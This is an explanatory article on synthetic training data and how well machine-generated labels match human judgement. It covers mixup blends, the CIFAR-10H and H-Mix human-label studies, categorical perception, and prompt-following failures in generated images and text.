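# Synthetic training data and whether people agree with machine-generated examples

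## What synthetic training data is and when human agreement is the right test

Synthetic training data consists of examples that a program or model made, rather than ones that people recorded from the world or wrote, for training a machine-learning model. An image classifier learns from pictures paired with the names of the things in them, and a language model learns from running text and then from questions paired with good answers. People used to supply nearly all of this data by taking photographs, writing web pages or typing in labels for pay. Programs and other models now supply a large part of it.

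Each synthetic example comes with an intended label, which is the category, answer or preference that the generating process attaches to it. For example, a picture may be labeled "heron", a comment may be labeled "toxic", or the first of two answers may be marked as better. Training can start before anyone has looked at the examples, and developers often don't test whether people would choose the same labels.

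### How an example gets its label

A generating process can attach the intended label by formula, by request or by annotation. These methods are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways.

A formula label is calculated. The mixup technique, for example, blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% truck gets the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 truck". Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, chose this technique to study human perception partly because they could set the mixing coefficient, the share that one of the two images contributes, exactly. Text can have formula labels too. For the dataset behind *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs put new numbers into about 3,000 arithmetic templates and recomputed the answers. A formula label correctly describes how an example was made.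 That is enough for arithmetic but may not be for a blended image, because a picture made from 70% dog and 30% truck may not look 70% like a dog.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open language model, describes using templates to generate legal questions. A program filled in random names, states and grounds for suing, and the question was whether "complete diversity" exists, meaning that no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant. NVIDIA then had a model reword some of the questions for variety. For those questions, a label worked out from the template is right only if the rewording didn't change the facts.

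With a requested label, a developer tells a model what to produce, such as a toxic comment or a drawing of a heron, and that instruction becomes the label. PleIAs did this at scale. Before a model wrote each question, a program drew settings for six properties, including the type of question, its complexity and the kind of user asking. A fifth of the examples were meant to get a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so the model had to write questions that were absurd, ambiguous or based on something false. A requested label is correct if the model followed the instruction, but models do so unevenly. A comment meant to be toxic may only be rude, and a drawing meant to show a heron may show an egret.

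In annotation, a model labels or ranks an item that already exists. For example, NVIDIA sampled paragraphs from court decisions and had a Qwen model (from a family of open Chinese models) sort them by function into facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. A judge wrote each paragraph, but the pairing of paragraph and label is synthetic. Rankings work the same way, though the terms can mislead. In the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) lists a dataset called "Synthetic Human Preference" and names eleven models as its generators.

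Real pipelines combine these routes. For another legal dataset, NVIDIA had a model find clauses of a given type in real contracts (annotation) and then write a counterexample to each one (request). The model identified clauses poorly for seven types, including one as simple-sounding as a contract's effective date, evidently because it was applying somewhat different definitions from the human annotators. To fix this, NVIDIA wrote longer prompts based on the codebook, the written definitions and rules that the annotators of the original contracts had used to assign labels.

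### Human categories, hard labels and soft labels

Whether a label is right depends on what belongs in the category, and human categories are untidy. Psychologists first thought that people learn categories as rules or definitions. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) recount how Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues overturned that view in the 1970s. They found that natural categories lack defining features and that their members are linked by family resemblance. Some members are also more typical than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. One later theory holds that people compare a new thing with the category's average member, called the prototype. A rival theory holds that they compare it with all the members they remember. In both theories, belonging to a category is a matter of degree.

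People will therefore disagree about examples near the border between two categories, and a hard label, which names only one category, doesn't record that disagreement. The human label distribution, meaning the share of people who choose each category for an example, is a fuller target. A soft label can match this distribution because it spreads probability over several categories.

CIFAR-10H is a large measurement of such shares. It builds on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as cat, deer, ship and truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers each sort 200 of the 10,000 test images. They dropped 14 workers who failed too many of the obvious images included as attention checks. That left 511,400 judgements, with an average of 51 and a minimum of 47 per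 image. People agree almost completely on most images. Battleday and colleagues report from the same data that disagreements are most often between dog and cat, horse and deer, or automobile and truck.

The choice of label changes which predictions training favours. The usual penalty, or loss, for one image is −Σ p(c) log q(c), where the sum runs over the categories c, p(c) is the probability that the label gives to c, and q(c) is the probability that the model gives to it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people see a cat in a blurred image and 40 see a dog. Under the hard label "cat", a model that puts 99% on cat and the rest on dog has a loss of 0.01, while one that puts 60% on cat and the rest on dog has a loss of 0.51, so training pushes towards certainty. Under the soft label, which gives 60% to cat and 40% to dog, the losses are 1.85 and 0.67, so training favours the less certain model. Peterson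 and colleagues point out that the hard label is the best estimate only if people would never choose any other category for that image.

They then trained eight types of image network on both kinds of label. With the human soft labels, average accuracy rose modestly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical pictures, such as zebras in place of horses. The loss on the less typical pictures fell much further, from 2.9 to 1.8. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the retrained networks were also far less confident in their wrong answers.

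The closer fit to people depends on more than the labels' softness. After further training, a network called VGG had a loss against the human shares of 0.54 with ordinary labels, 0.47 with mixup's blended labels and 0.34 with the human ones. A program can divide probability between two categories differently from how people would.

The human shares need careful interpretation. No worker judged the same image twice, so a 60/40 split could mean that everybody was unsure, or that two groups were each certain of different answers. Some of the doubt in CIFAR-10H also comes from the images' low resolution. Battleday and colleagues compare this to removing information, which differs from showing people a sharp picture of a borderline object. The workers were also one particular group, and *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes whether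 people from different cultures represent the world in the same way as an open question in cognitive science. This probably matters little for a photograph of a truck, but it could matter a great deal for the label "toxic", where even a precise distribution would be irrelevant if it came from the wrong population.

### Where people set the standard and where they do not

Human agreement is the right test of a label when human judgement determines whether the label is correct. Labels for toxicity, emotion and which answer is better are all of this kind. If readers across the relevant population find a comment harmless, no separate measurement could show that it is toxic.

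A photograph of a bird shows a real animal that either was a heron or wasn't, and the photographer may know which. A generated picture has no real bird behind it, so its label can only be judged by what viewers would call it, or what ornithologists would call it if the model is meant for them. Synthetic images therefore depend more on human judgement than the photographs they replace.

Other labels can be checked without asking people whether they agree. Tests can check code, a compiler can check a formal proof, and a sum has one correct answer however many people get it wrong. For its later training stages, NVIDIA lists compilers and numerical checks among its automatic filters. For conversation quality, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. According to the same model card, internal audits found that some of the models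 generating the data had produced reasoning and answers that leaned towards particular political entities or nationalist narratives. NVIDIA removed these with keyword filters. A compiler couldn't have caught them, because readers have to judge whether a passage leans this way.

Human agreement is often the right test for only part of an example. Tests can show whether a piece of code works, but people have to judge whether the explanation beside it is clear and whether the tests capture what the user wanted. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Legal and medical categories fall in between. For example, what counts as a contract's effective date is a human convention, but lawyers set that convention and record it in a codebook, so agreement among untrained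 readers is weak evidence about it.

Even when an outside check exists, developers may not run it. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six open language models in November 2026 and generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of text for them (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team explains in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that most of this text is unverified. They chose not to compare the maths solutions with reference answers or run the code. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so in effect every token is a label. A solution that contains "2+2=5" has one wrong label among thousands of right ones, and discarding the whole solution would waste the right ones and make the data less varied. The team does remove defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as text that breaks off or repeats in a loop.

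This argument is reasonable for running text, but it does not apply to an example meant to teach one category. If a classifier's training set marks a harmless comment as toxic, that example has no correct labels around the mistake to outweigh it. The argument also depends on errors being random. A generator that has misunderstood a category is likely to err in the same direction every time, and more data of the same kind will not average that out.

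### How much training data is synthetic

Several developers of open models now disclose figures. The table also draws on *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), which covers a model with 400 billion parameters, and *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large language model.

| Model | Training text | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
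| K2-Horizon, four of the six models (*K2-Horizon*) | 22 trillion tokens | About 10 trillion tokens synthetic |
| Trinity Large (Sirovatka and colleagues) | 17 trillion tokens, from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for the mix |
| Baguettotron (*It's All Training*) | A dataset of almost 80 billion tokens | All synthetic, grown mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles |
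| Nemotron 3 Ultra (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | 20 trillion tokens | Filtered and synthetic web text together: about 49% of the first phase, 38% of the second |
| Motif 3 (*Motif 3*) | 12.5 trillion tokens | About 70% from NVIDIA's released datasets |

Based on the first two rows, synthetic data made up more than two-fifths of the training mix for K2-Horizon and about two-fifths for Trinity Large, if everything generated was used. PleIAs trained only on synthetic data, though its models were small. Before that, Phi-1.5 (2023) was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, and later Phi models brought back selected web pages.

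The NVIDIA percentages combine rewritten web pages with human-written pages that NVIDIA only filtered, so they don't show how much of the data is synthetic. NVIDIA's model card gives a better sense of the volume. It lists 416 billion tokens of synthetic text based on Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), 390 billion of machine-translated web text, and 35 billion of factual questions generated from Wikipedia.

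The Motif figure doesn't measure the synthetic share either, because NVIDIA's releases contain both synthetic and non-synthetic text. It does show how widely one developer's data is used. Any labelling error in those releases is now in the training data of at least two companies' models.

All of these numbers come from developers who publish a lot about their models. According to *It's All Training*, many frontier laboratories build synthetic datasets in-house, and none of those datasets are public.

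Cost partly explains why so much synthetic data reaches a model without anyone having looked at it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares what a fixed budget buys when a developer refines a trained model. In that study, 10,000 human-labelled examples cost $13,000, or $1.30 each. At that price $1,000 buys about 770 examples, which the researchers considered too few to train on meaningfully. Synthetic examples, for which a model judges which answer is better, cost orders of magnitude less. Human labels also cost less when the judgements are simple. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 images, which is under a cent per judgement and about 38 cents for the full distribution of labels on one image. The K2 Team generated reasoning for 250 million maths problems. For a dataset of that size, one human judgement per example would cost nearly $2 million at the CIFAR-10H rate and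 $325 million at $1.30 each.

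## A complete check: people judging blended images

Blended images are mixed in a known proportion, which people can try to guess. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, presented at a 2023 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, Collins and colleagues showed blends to 159 people, compared their answers with the true proportion, and retrained image classifiers on those answers. In an earlier version of the work, *Web-based Elicitation of Human Perception on mixup Data*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should check whether synthetic data matches human perception and, if it doesn't, test whether relabelling by people produces a better model.

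### How mixup makes an example

With λ as the mixing coefficient, mixup computes the new image and its label as follows:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two original images, as grids of pixel values, and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, as lists of probabilities. In a blend of 70% dog and 30% truck, λ is 0.7, so a pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the truck picture gets brightness 170. The label gives zero probability to every category other than dog and truck.

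The training program usually draws a new λ for each batch of images, so the network rarely trains on the same blend twice. This training teaches the network to change its prediction at a steady rate as one image fades into another. Networks trained with mixup tend to do better on new images, have confidence that better matches their accuracy, and be harder to fool deliberately. Developers use mixup for these benefits, which don't depend on the labels matching what people see.

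The two formulas can have different coefficients, so Collins and colleagues gave them separate symbols, λf for the images and λg for the labels. Standard mixup assumes that the two are equal, which researchers can test by asking people for their own estimate, λh. If someone answers 0.10 for a blend with a λf of 0.30, their estimate differs from the formula by 0.20, in the direction of the dog. When an image generator draws a heron and a viewer calls it an egret, there is also a mismatch, but no known quantity inside the generator shows how large it is.

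### Why psychology predicts an S-shaped curve

Psychologists often make stimuli that change in equal steps from one category to another, but people's answers usually don't change as evenly. The classic example is speech. The sounds "ba" and "pa" differ in how soon the voice starts, and a synthesiser can vary that delay smoothly. *Categorical Perception* (Harnad, 2003) recounts that Liberman and colleagues reported in 1957 that listeners heard every sound in such a series as either "ba" or "pa".

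Later experiments showed that listeners can tell two ba's apart, but the difference sounds much smaller than an equal physical difference across the category boundary. Harnad therefore defines categorical perception as perceiving differences within a category as smaller, differences between categories as larger, or both.

In the strictest version of the theory, people tell two stimuli apart only by their categories. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) gives this version's prediction for a task in which a listener hears sounds A and B, then a third sound that repeats one of them, and has to say which. The predicted chance of a correct answer is [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²] / 2, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the listener would put A and B in a given category. If the two probabilities are equal, the listener can only guess and should be right 50% of the time. If they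 are 0.9 and 0.1, the listener should be right 82% of the time. Listeners generally do better than this, so they must also retain some information finer than the category.

The effect also appears in vision. Goldstone and Hendrickson review studies that used computer morphs between faces and between familiar objects. In these studies, people were best at telling neighbouring images apart near the category boundary. Training can also create the effect. After people learned to sort squares by brightness, they became better at distinguishing brightnesses, most of all at the boundary they had learned.

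Plotting people's category answers against the physical mixture gives an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. *Rapid auditory and phonemic processing relies on the left planum temporale* describes this curve as a highly replicated sign that a listener hears two separate categories. *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* reports the same shape for a series between two categories named "Cax" and "Miv", with the steepest point almost exactly halfway along. For blended images, the theory predicts that a picture made from 25% truck will look less than 25% truck, and one made from 75% truck will look more than 75%. A typical S-curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−8(λ − 0.5))), gives 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 where mixup's labels are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

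An S-curve doesn't always show that perception is categorical. When people have to choose one of two answers, random noise in their perception also affects how steep the curve is. *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the "cocktail party"* discusses this problem and the argument that a sliding scale gives a purer measure. There is also good evidence that perception stays graded even when people have to choose. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which listeners who correctly clicked on a picture of a beach looked more at a picture of a peach as the sound moved towards "peach". Collins and colleagues used a slider in their main task, so people whose perception changed evenly could give answers that formed a straight line.

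Pixel blends also differ from morphs between two faces, which pass through other possible faces. A blend looks like a double exposure, with both sets of outlines present. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, found that people tend to see one picture and miss the other. Half of their 600 online participants saw equally weighted pixel blends for a tenth of a second and typed what they had seen. They reported one of the images in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%. The best single predictor of which image they reported was edge strength, which was correct 74% of the time, while average brightness was useless as a predictor.

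The other participants saw images that combined two photographs by their spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that make up a picture. One photograph supplied the strength of each pattern and the other its position. Nobody reported seeing the photograph that supplied the strengths. A formula's account of what went into an image can therefore differ greatly from what people see in it. If edges often determine what people see, how far their answers differ from mixup's label should depend on the two particular photographs as well as on λ and the categories.

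### Finding the halfway image

In their first task, Collins and colleagues fixed the label at an even split between two categories and asked people to find the blended image that matched it. They made 249 pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, with the two images in each pair from different categories, and blended each pair at 11 coefficients, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, producing 2,739 images.

Seventy people took part, each using one of two interfaces. In "Construct", 45 people saw one blend at a time and pressed keys to move it towards one category or the other. About half of them started from a coefficient of 0.1 and the rest from 0.9, in case the starting point affected where they stopped. Participants could also have found the middle by counting key presses, so the other 25 used "Select-Shuffled", which showed all 11 blends at once in random order.

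Both interfaces named the two categories and asked which image 100 other online workers would be most likely to see as a 50/50 combination. Researchers who collect careful judgements often recommend this kind of third-person question. But it measures what people expect others to see, so someone who sees an image differently from most people might not say so.

On average, people chose images close to the true midpoint. The interface made little difference. For a typical pair, the average choices from two versions of the task differed by only 0.05 to 0.06. The starting point had no strong effect either. Individuals varied more, and a substantial portion chose something other than the 50/50 image.

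Collins and colleagues counted a pair as highly relabelled if the average choice was at least 0.15 away from 0.5. Of the 249 pairs, 101 were highly relabelled in at least one version of the task, but only nine were in every version. Many of the 101 are probably noise. Each participant judged 30 different pairs, so each version collected only about three judgements per pair, and people who saw a pair again typically changed their choice by 0.1. The nine pairs are firmer evidence that people don't see some even blends as even.

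### Estimating the mixture

The second task reversed the question. Participants saw a blend, learned which two categories had gone into it, and used a slider to predict what combination others would say had made it. They used a second slider to predict how confident others would be. Collins and colleagues made 46 blends for each of the 45 pairs of categories, or 2,070 in all, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Each of the 81 participants judged about 60 images, so each image received just over two judgements on average.

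They released the three interfaces as the HILL MixE Suite (Human-in-the-Loop Mixup Elicitation) and all the study's answers as a dataset called H-Mix.

The median answers formed a rough S-shaped curve. It passed close to 0.5 for even blends and bent away from the straight line on either side, as the work on categorical perception predicted. But the spread around the medians was wide, and the curves for individual pairs of categories varied in shape. Some were close to straight, and in a few, adding more of a category made people see less of it.

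The S-shaped curve appeared only with a fairly large sample. *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge*, a master's dissertation (Collins, 2022), reports the first batch of the same experiment, in which 33 people judged 810 images. Their median answers followed the straight line closely. Collins suspected that averaging had hidden differences between people, because answers for single images and for some category pairs, such as deer and airplane, were far from the line. The overall S shape is therefore less certain than the variation among images.

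The match at the midpoint is also weaker evidence for mixup's labels than it seems. The choice of which photograph in a pair counts as the first is arbitrary, so blends dominated by the first should roughly balance those dominated by the second. The overall median would then be near 0.5 even if nobody saw any blend as an even mixture. The same thing can happen with a single image. If one person answers 0.9 and another answers 0.1, their average matches a label of 0.5, which neither of them would accept.

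For some images, people's judgments differ greatly from the labels mixup uses. Participants judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 0.99 one animal and 0.01 the other, while mixup would train a network to split its prediction equally between the two.

People were aware that some blends were hard to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence fell from 0.79 for the clearest group of images to 0.63 for the least clear. In the first batch, confidence was lowest for even blends, and it was also lower when both original photographs were ambiguous. Collins and colleagues called a photograph ambiguous if the entropy, −Σ p log p, of its human label distribution in CIFAR-10H was 0.5 or more. Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same category and grows as the answers spread out. With natural logarithms, an 80/20 split gives about 0.5.

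However, people's judgments weren't significantly further from the true coefficient when the original images were ambiguous, so developers couldn't use the existing CIFAR-10H labels to predict which blends people would relabel most.

Carelessness doesn't easily explain the departures. Each participant judged two images again at the end, and their answers typically changed by only 0.03 in the estimated mixture and 0.05 in confidence. The repeats came about six minutes after the originals, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. H-Mix also has too few judgements per image to distinguish a real difference in perception between two people from one person's odd answer.

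### What people see without being told the categories

The slider only let people divide an image between the two categories that had gone into it. Someone who thought a blend of a horse and a ship looked like a frog had no way to say so. Collins and colleagues therefore ran a small pilot in which eight people judged 100 of the blends, two people per image. The participants knew that each image combined others, but not which categories had gone into it. They named the category they thought others would find most probable and gave it a percentage, added a second one if they wished, and ruled out any that were definitely absent.

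The probability that participants gave to the source categories had a correlation of 0.52 with the mixing coefficient. But on average, they put 38.3% of their probability on categories that were not in the blend. Someone who spread probability evenly over all ten categories would put 80% on the eight wrong ones, so participants recognised much of what was in the blends.

Part of the 38.3% comes from how the researchers turned answers into labels. Participants gave percentages for at most two categories, and a rule then spread some probability over any others they hadn't ruled out. The pilot was also very small. Still, mixup's label always gives the other eight categories exactly zero, and people confidently chose one of those eight for some of the example images. A better λ would not fix the labels for these images, because λ only divides the probability between the two categories being blended.

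### Retraining with the human answers

Collins and colleagues then tested whether labels closer to human perception make a better classifier. They trained two kinds of image network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs plus the 2,070 blends, varying only the labels on the blends. For each set of labels, they trained each kind of network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

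They tested the networks on 3,000 other photographs, using three measures for which lower is better. The first, cross-entropy, is the same loss as before, calculated against the human label distributions in CIFAR-10H. The second is the loss after an attack that shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. The third, calibration error, is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

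| Labels on the 2,070 blends | Cross-entropy | Loss under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blends used | 2.02 ± 0.12 | 13.12 ± 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 ± 0.13 | 12.81 ± 2.84 | 0.24 |
| Uniform over ten categories | 2.16 ± 0.14 | 12.71 ± 2.79 | 0.25 |
| Mixup | 1.65 ± 0.11 | 10.62 ± 2.44 | 0.23 |
| Average human estimate | 1.78 ± 0.12 | 11.69 ± 2.90 | 0.24 |
| Average human estimate, softened by confidence | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 8.89 ± 1.59 | 0.19 |

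Replacing mixup's coefficient with the average human estimate made the results slightly worse, although the margins overlap. Collins and colleagues highlighted this result, noting that aligning a model with human perception doesn't always improve its performance. But an average of about two judgements is noisy, whereas mixup's coefficient isn't, so the test doesn't show that accurate human labels would be worse.

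The best result in the table also used people's confidence. When people were unsure about a blend, the researchers moved some of its probability away from the two source categories and spread it over all ten. Cross-entropy fell to 1.48, clearly below the 1.78 for the unsoftened human labels and at the edge of the margin around mixup's 1.65. The margins for the attack are too wide to establish an improvement there.

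The researchers also tried using each person's answer as a separate label instead of averaging the answers. With confidence included, this gave a cross-entropy of 1.44, too close to 1.48 to be a clear gain. The difference was larger in the first batch, where Collins reports 2.01 for separate answers and 2.27 for averaged ones, both without confidence. This is puzzling because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so if each answer gets equal weight, training on separate answers has the same average loss as training on their mean. The improvement may therefore come from extra variation during training, and it is not good evidence that averaging lost useful information about the image.

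People can't relabel every blend that mixup makes. Collins trained for 200 passes over 7,000 images, so full mixup could produce up to 1.4 million different blends. Participants took a median of 8.4 seconds per image and were paid $8 an hour, or just under two cents a judgement. At that rate, getting one judgement on each blend would cost about $26,000 for a single training run on a very small dataset.

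As a substitute, Collins and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the human answers for each of the 45 pairs of categories. During training, a program used the curve for each pair to label new blends. These labels made no difference beyond the margin of error. Cross-entropy was 1.15 with ordinary mixup labels and 1.16 with the fitted curves, each with a margin of 0.08, and calibration error was 0.10 for both.

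There are at least two plausible reasons for this. Each curve was based on 46 images spread over five coefficients, so a few odd images could distort it. A curve for a whole pair of categories also gives every bird-cat blend with the same λ the same label, even though one bird may have strong outlines and another may fade into the background. The curves also left out confidence, the one human signal that had helped.

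Both figures in this experiment are much better than the 1.48 from the best human labels in the table. The networks gained more from an endless supply of new blends with mixup's own labels than from 2,070 blends with carefully softened human labels. The benefit of closer agreement with people has to be weighed against the quantity of data that a formula can label for free.

### Whether softening alone explains the gain

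The improvement from 1.78 to 1.48 could have come from people's information about which blends are ambiguous, or just from using less extreme labels. Networks trained on only 7,000 photographs tend to be overconfident, and cross-entropy gives confident mistakes a high loss. A network that gives the correct category a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9 on that image, while one that gives it 5% has a loss of 3.0. Anything that makes the network less confident may therefore help, whether or not it comes from people.

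According to the study's supplement, Collins and colleagues softened the labels by setting the amount of smoothing to 50 × 0.0001^ω, where ω is the confidence. In the usual form of additive smoothing, a program adds this amount to every category and then rescales the total to 1. At a confidence of 0.79, about 21% of the probability would end up on the eight categories that weren't in the blend. At 0.63, the share would be about 48%. These are large changes to a label that originally gave those categories zero probability, though they are in the same range as the 38.3% from the pilot.

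The researchers chose 50 and 0.0001 from 30 combinations by testing on other CIFAR-10 photographs. This means they tuned the softness of the human labels to work well, but did not soften the mixup labels in the comparison.

Two further experiments could separate the explanations. One would soften the ordinary mixup labels by an equally well-tuned amount. The other would shuffle the human confidence scores among the images, which keeps the overall softness but removes the information about particular blends. The supplement contains neither experiment. Other researchers could run both because H-Mix includes the confidence scores, but they may have to rebuild the training setup. In September 2025, the page where Collins and colleagues share the data still described the training code as "to be posted shortly".

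Other experiments in the dissertation suggest that softness can provide much of the benefit without human answers. In full mixup, Collins multiplied the training loss for each blend by log 2 / H, where H is the entropy of the network's own prediction, and kept the multiplier between 0.7 and 1. H equals log 2 when the network divides its prediction evenly between two categories, so this reduces the loss only when the prediction is more uncertain than that. Cross-entropy fell from 1.25 to 1.05 and the loss under attack from 10.5 to 3.3, although calibration error rose from 0.087 to 0.102. The human answers had inspired the method, but the training used no human judgements.

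Collins also compared human soft labels with label smoothing on ordinary photographs. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of every label, in this case 5%, and spreads it evenly over all the categories. A deer image therefore gets the same small probability of being a ship as of being a dog, though people would not consider the two equally likely. Judged against CIFAR-10H, label smoothing had a cross-entropy of 1.37 and human soft labels had 1.28, which is close given the margins of error. Label smoothing did slightly better on calibration and under adversarial attack. On a small set of images with richer human labels, the human labels again had the lower cross-entropy, at 2.36 against 2.67.

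However, soft labels have to keep some information about the image. Uniform labels, the softest possible, gave a cross-entropy of 2.16 in the main experiment, the worst in the table. On this evidence, softening probably accounts for a good part of the gain, but it is unclear how much people added by indicating which blends should have softer labels.

### Limits and proposed research

CIFAR-10's low resolution can make images hard to make out even before blending, so people might agree with mixup more, or less, on sharper pictures. All participants lived in the United States and spoke English as a first language. The study gave them no practice in judging their own certainty, which people are often poor at, so a confidence of 0.8 may not mean that they would be right 80% of the time. How a person sees a blend may also change from moment to moment, as it does when each eye sees a different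 picture.

Collins and colleagues had picked blends at random, and suggested that future work choose the ones where a human answer would be most useful. They also wanted to know which human labels had made the networks worse, since removing those might improve the results. To reduce the cost of human labelling, they suggested training a model to predict the coefficient a person would give, and finding ways for automatic labels to reflect human confidence. After the pilot, they recommended new labelling formulas that can assign probability to categories outside the original pair. They left open why some pairs of categories produce such different curves.

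H-Mix could also serve as a test set. Researchers could show the same blends to a trained classifier, without retraining it, and measure how closely its predictions match the human estimates. They would have to collect new judgements for other kinds of data, including audio and video, and Collins and colleagues called for more diverse participants in that work.

They also noted that the Select-Shuffled interface would work with any collection of synthetic examples, since it only asks people to choose the one that best fits a description. A developer could use it to find out which of 11 generated pictures looks most like a heron. But unless the pictures were made with a mixing coefficient, the answers wouldn't show how far the others are from the category.

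## How generated images and text come to differ from human categories

Pictures and comments generated on request have no mixing coefficient to compare with people's answers, so a checker has to judge whether the label fits from the example itself. Some failures are obvious in a single picture, but others appear only when someone compares many examples or several people's answers.

### The generator did not follow the request

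Some researchers assume that the prompt guarantees a generated image's label. Li, Mao and Matsui (2025), in *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images*, write that such images "inherently carry accurate labels". They generated 100 images for each category with the prompt "A photo of" plus the category's name, and used them to correct wrong labels on real photographs. A network turned every image, real or generated, into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the lists for each category's 100 generated images into a prototype. They relabelled a photograph if its similarity to a prototype, combined with a classifier's confidence, was high enough. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 70% label noise, this raised a classifier's accuracy from 40% to 54%.

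The method helps, but Li, Mao and Matsui don't report having people check the pictures. Their result doesn't depend on every picture being right, because an average over 100 pictures barely changes if a few show the wrong thing. A classifier trained directly on those few would learn wrong labels.

The way generators work gives reason to expect some mismatches. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. To make a picture, it starts with random noise and removes some at each step, guided by the prompt. It never compares the finished picture with the prompt. A concept that web captions rarely mention, or use loosely, is therefore likely to come out wrong more often.

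In an early survey, *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) showed 20 graduate students 40 images and asked whether each contained the intended object. The students found it 96% of the time in real photographs and 86% of the time in pictures generated from the category's name. But there were only ten images of each type, so one picture that nobody recognised would account for the whole difference.

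Later studies used more images or harder categories. For *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025), three annotators checked images for features that distinguish pairs of animal species that models confuse. They found the feature in 93 of 100 checks on real photographs and 84 of 100 on generated images. A picture without the feature may still show a convincing animal, but a classifier can't learn from it how to tell the two species apart.

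Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these checks in *CNS-Bench*. They generated 420,000 images of 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and added snow, cartoon style or one of 12 other changes at increasing strengths. To build a filter, they had 14 graduate students label about 2,700 difficult images, with two people judging each one. In the instructions' examples of failures, a ladybug with the right shape but no black dots counted as "partly class", and an unrecognisable saxophone counted as "not class".

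The researchers filtered out more than half of the generated images, leaving 192,168. People checked 300 of these and judged three, or 1%, to be outside their category. Labels can therefore be very reliable after filtering, but the 1% doesn't measure how often the generator failed to follow its prompts, because it excludes the discarded images.

The same check showed that a generator can carry out only part of a request. People could clearly identify the added change in only 24% of images at one of the weaker settings, and in 84% at the strongest. An image labelled "fox in snow" might show a fox without recognisable snow. Generators also often get quantities wrong, according to *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), which collects human judgements on how well images match each element of their prompts. Wrong quantities are comparatively easy to detect.

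Editing an image can also change parts of it that were meant to stay the same. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used a generator to change chosen attributes in existing pictures, then checked by hand the pairs that a classifier had flagged, recording whether the intended change had happened and whether anything else had changed. If an edit meant to recolour a bird's beak also alters its wings, the beak label is correct, but a model trained on the image may wrongly associate that label with the altered wings.

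Categories that take expertise to recognise are even harder for generators to depict. Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, asked six dermatology residents and attending physicians to name the skin condition in 30 pictures. They named the intended condition 25% of the time for images from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator, and 57% of the time for images from its successor, DALL-E 3. The right comparison is 72%, their score on real photographs, because even experts can't always diagnose from a picture. The study used only one image per condition from each generator, and both generators were several years old.

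The study also shows that realism is a poor guide to correctness. The doctors recognised every DALL-E 3 image as computer-generated but only 42% of the DALL-E 2 images. DALL-E 2's images looked more like real photographs, but the diseases in them were harder to identify than in DALL-E 3's cartoonish pictures, which included identifying details such as the scaly skin of psoriasis.

Newer generators still depict some categories unreliably from prompts alone. Hareli and David (2026), in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, found that elaborate prompts to FLUX.1-dev produced inconsistent facial expressions, as measured by a program that classifies emotions. They fine-tuned the generator on photographs of posed expressions and edited the results until the program gave the intended emotion a likelihood of at least 95%. They then showed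 each of 606 people one image, and the ratings confirmed that the images conveyed the intended emotions.

A generator may need little correction when the category is narrow and reference pictures are available. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026), an annotator who knew the types of defect compared generated images with real ones and rejected few of them. The check was meant only to catch obvious failures, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence about how common subtle ones were.

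Text generators fail to follow requests too. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) compared text from models of the time with human data of the same types. They reviewed more than 500 generated instructions, each of which pairs a task with an answer for training assistants. They found over 100 errors, mainly in questions with one correct answer. For example, one task was to list one country per line, and the answer was "(a)".

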